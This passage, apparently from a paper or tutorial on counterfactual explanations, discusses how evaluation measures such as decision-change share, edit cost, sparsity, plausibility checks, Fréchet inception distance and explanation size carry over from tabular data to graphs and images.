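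### Which measures still work?

The share of inputs whose decision changes is as useful for images as for tables. For graphs, it has to be reported with the distance limit and, if the summary applies the same change to several inputs, the tolerance for treating two changes as the same. A curve of this share against the distance limit would be better still, because one well-chosen limit can make either kind of summary look good.

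Cost needs a new unit, which can be edit distance for graphs and estimated visual difference for images, but neither measures effort. For example, a chemist may find it harder to replace one atom in the middle of a molecule than to attach a whole group at its end. Sparsity can be the number of edits to a graph, but for images it depends on a second network that recognises attributes and may make mistakes.

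Judging whether a counterfactual is plausible requires knowledge of the domain, such as how many bonds an atom can form. The usual measure of realism for images, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, so a few absurd images may hardly affect it. It therefore can't replace a check of individual images.

Of the measures used to compare explanations, size carries over worst to graphs and images. Anyone can read a single action such as "Savings +2", but a single direction in a latent space is a list of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret. People read the example pictures or molecules instead, so a study should report how many examples its participants saw and test whether those participants can predict which changes to a new input would alter the decision.
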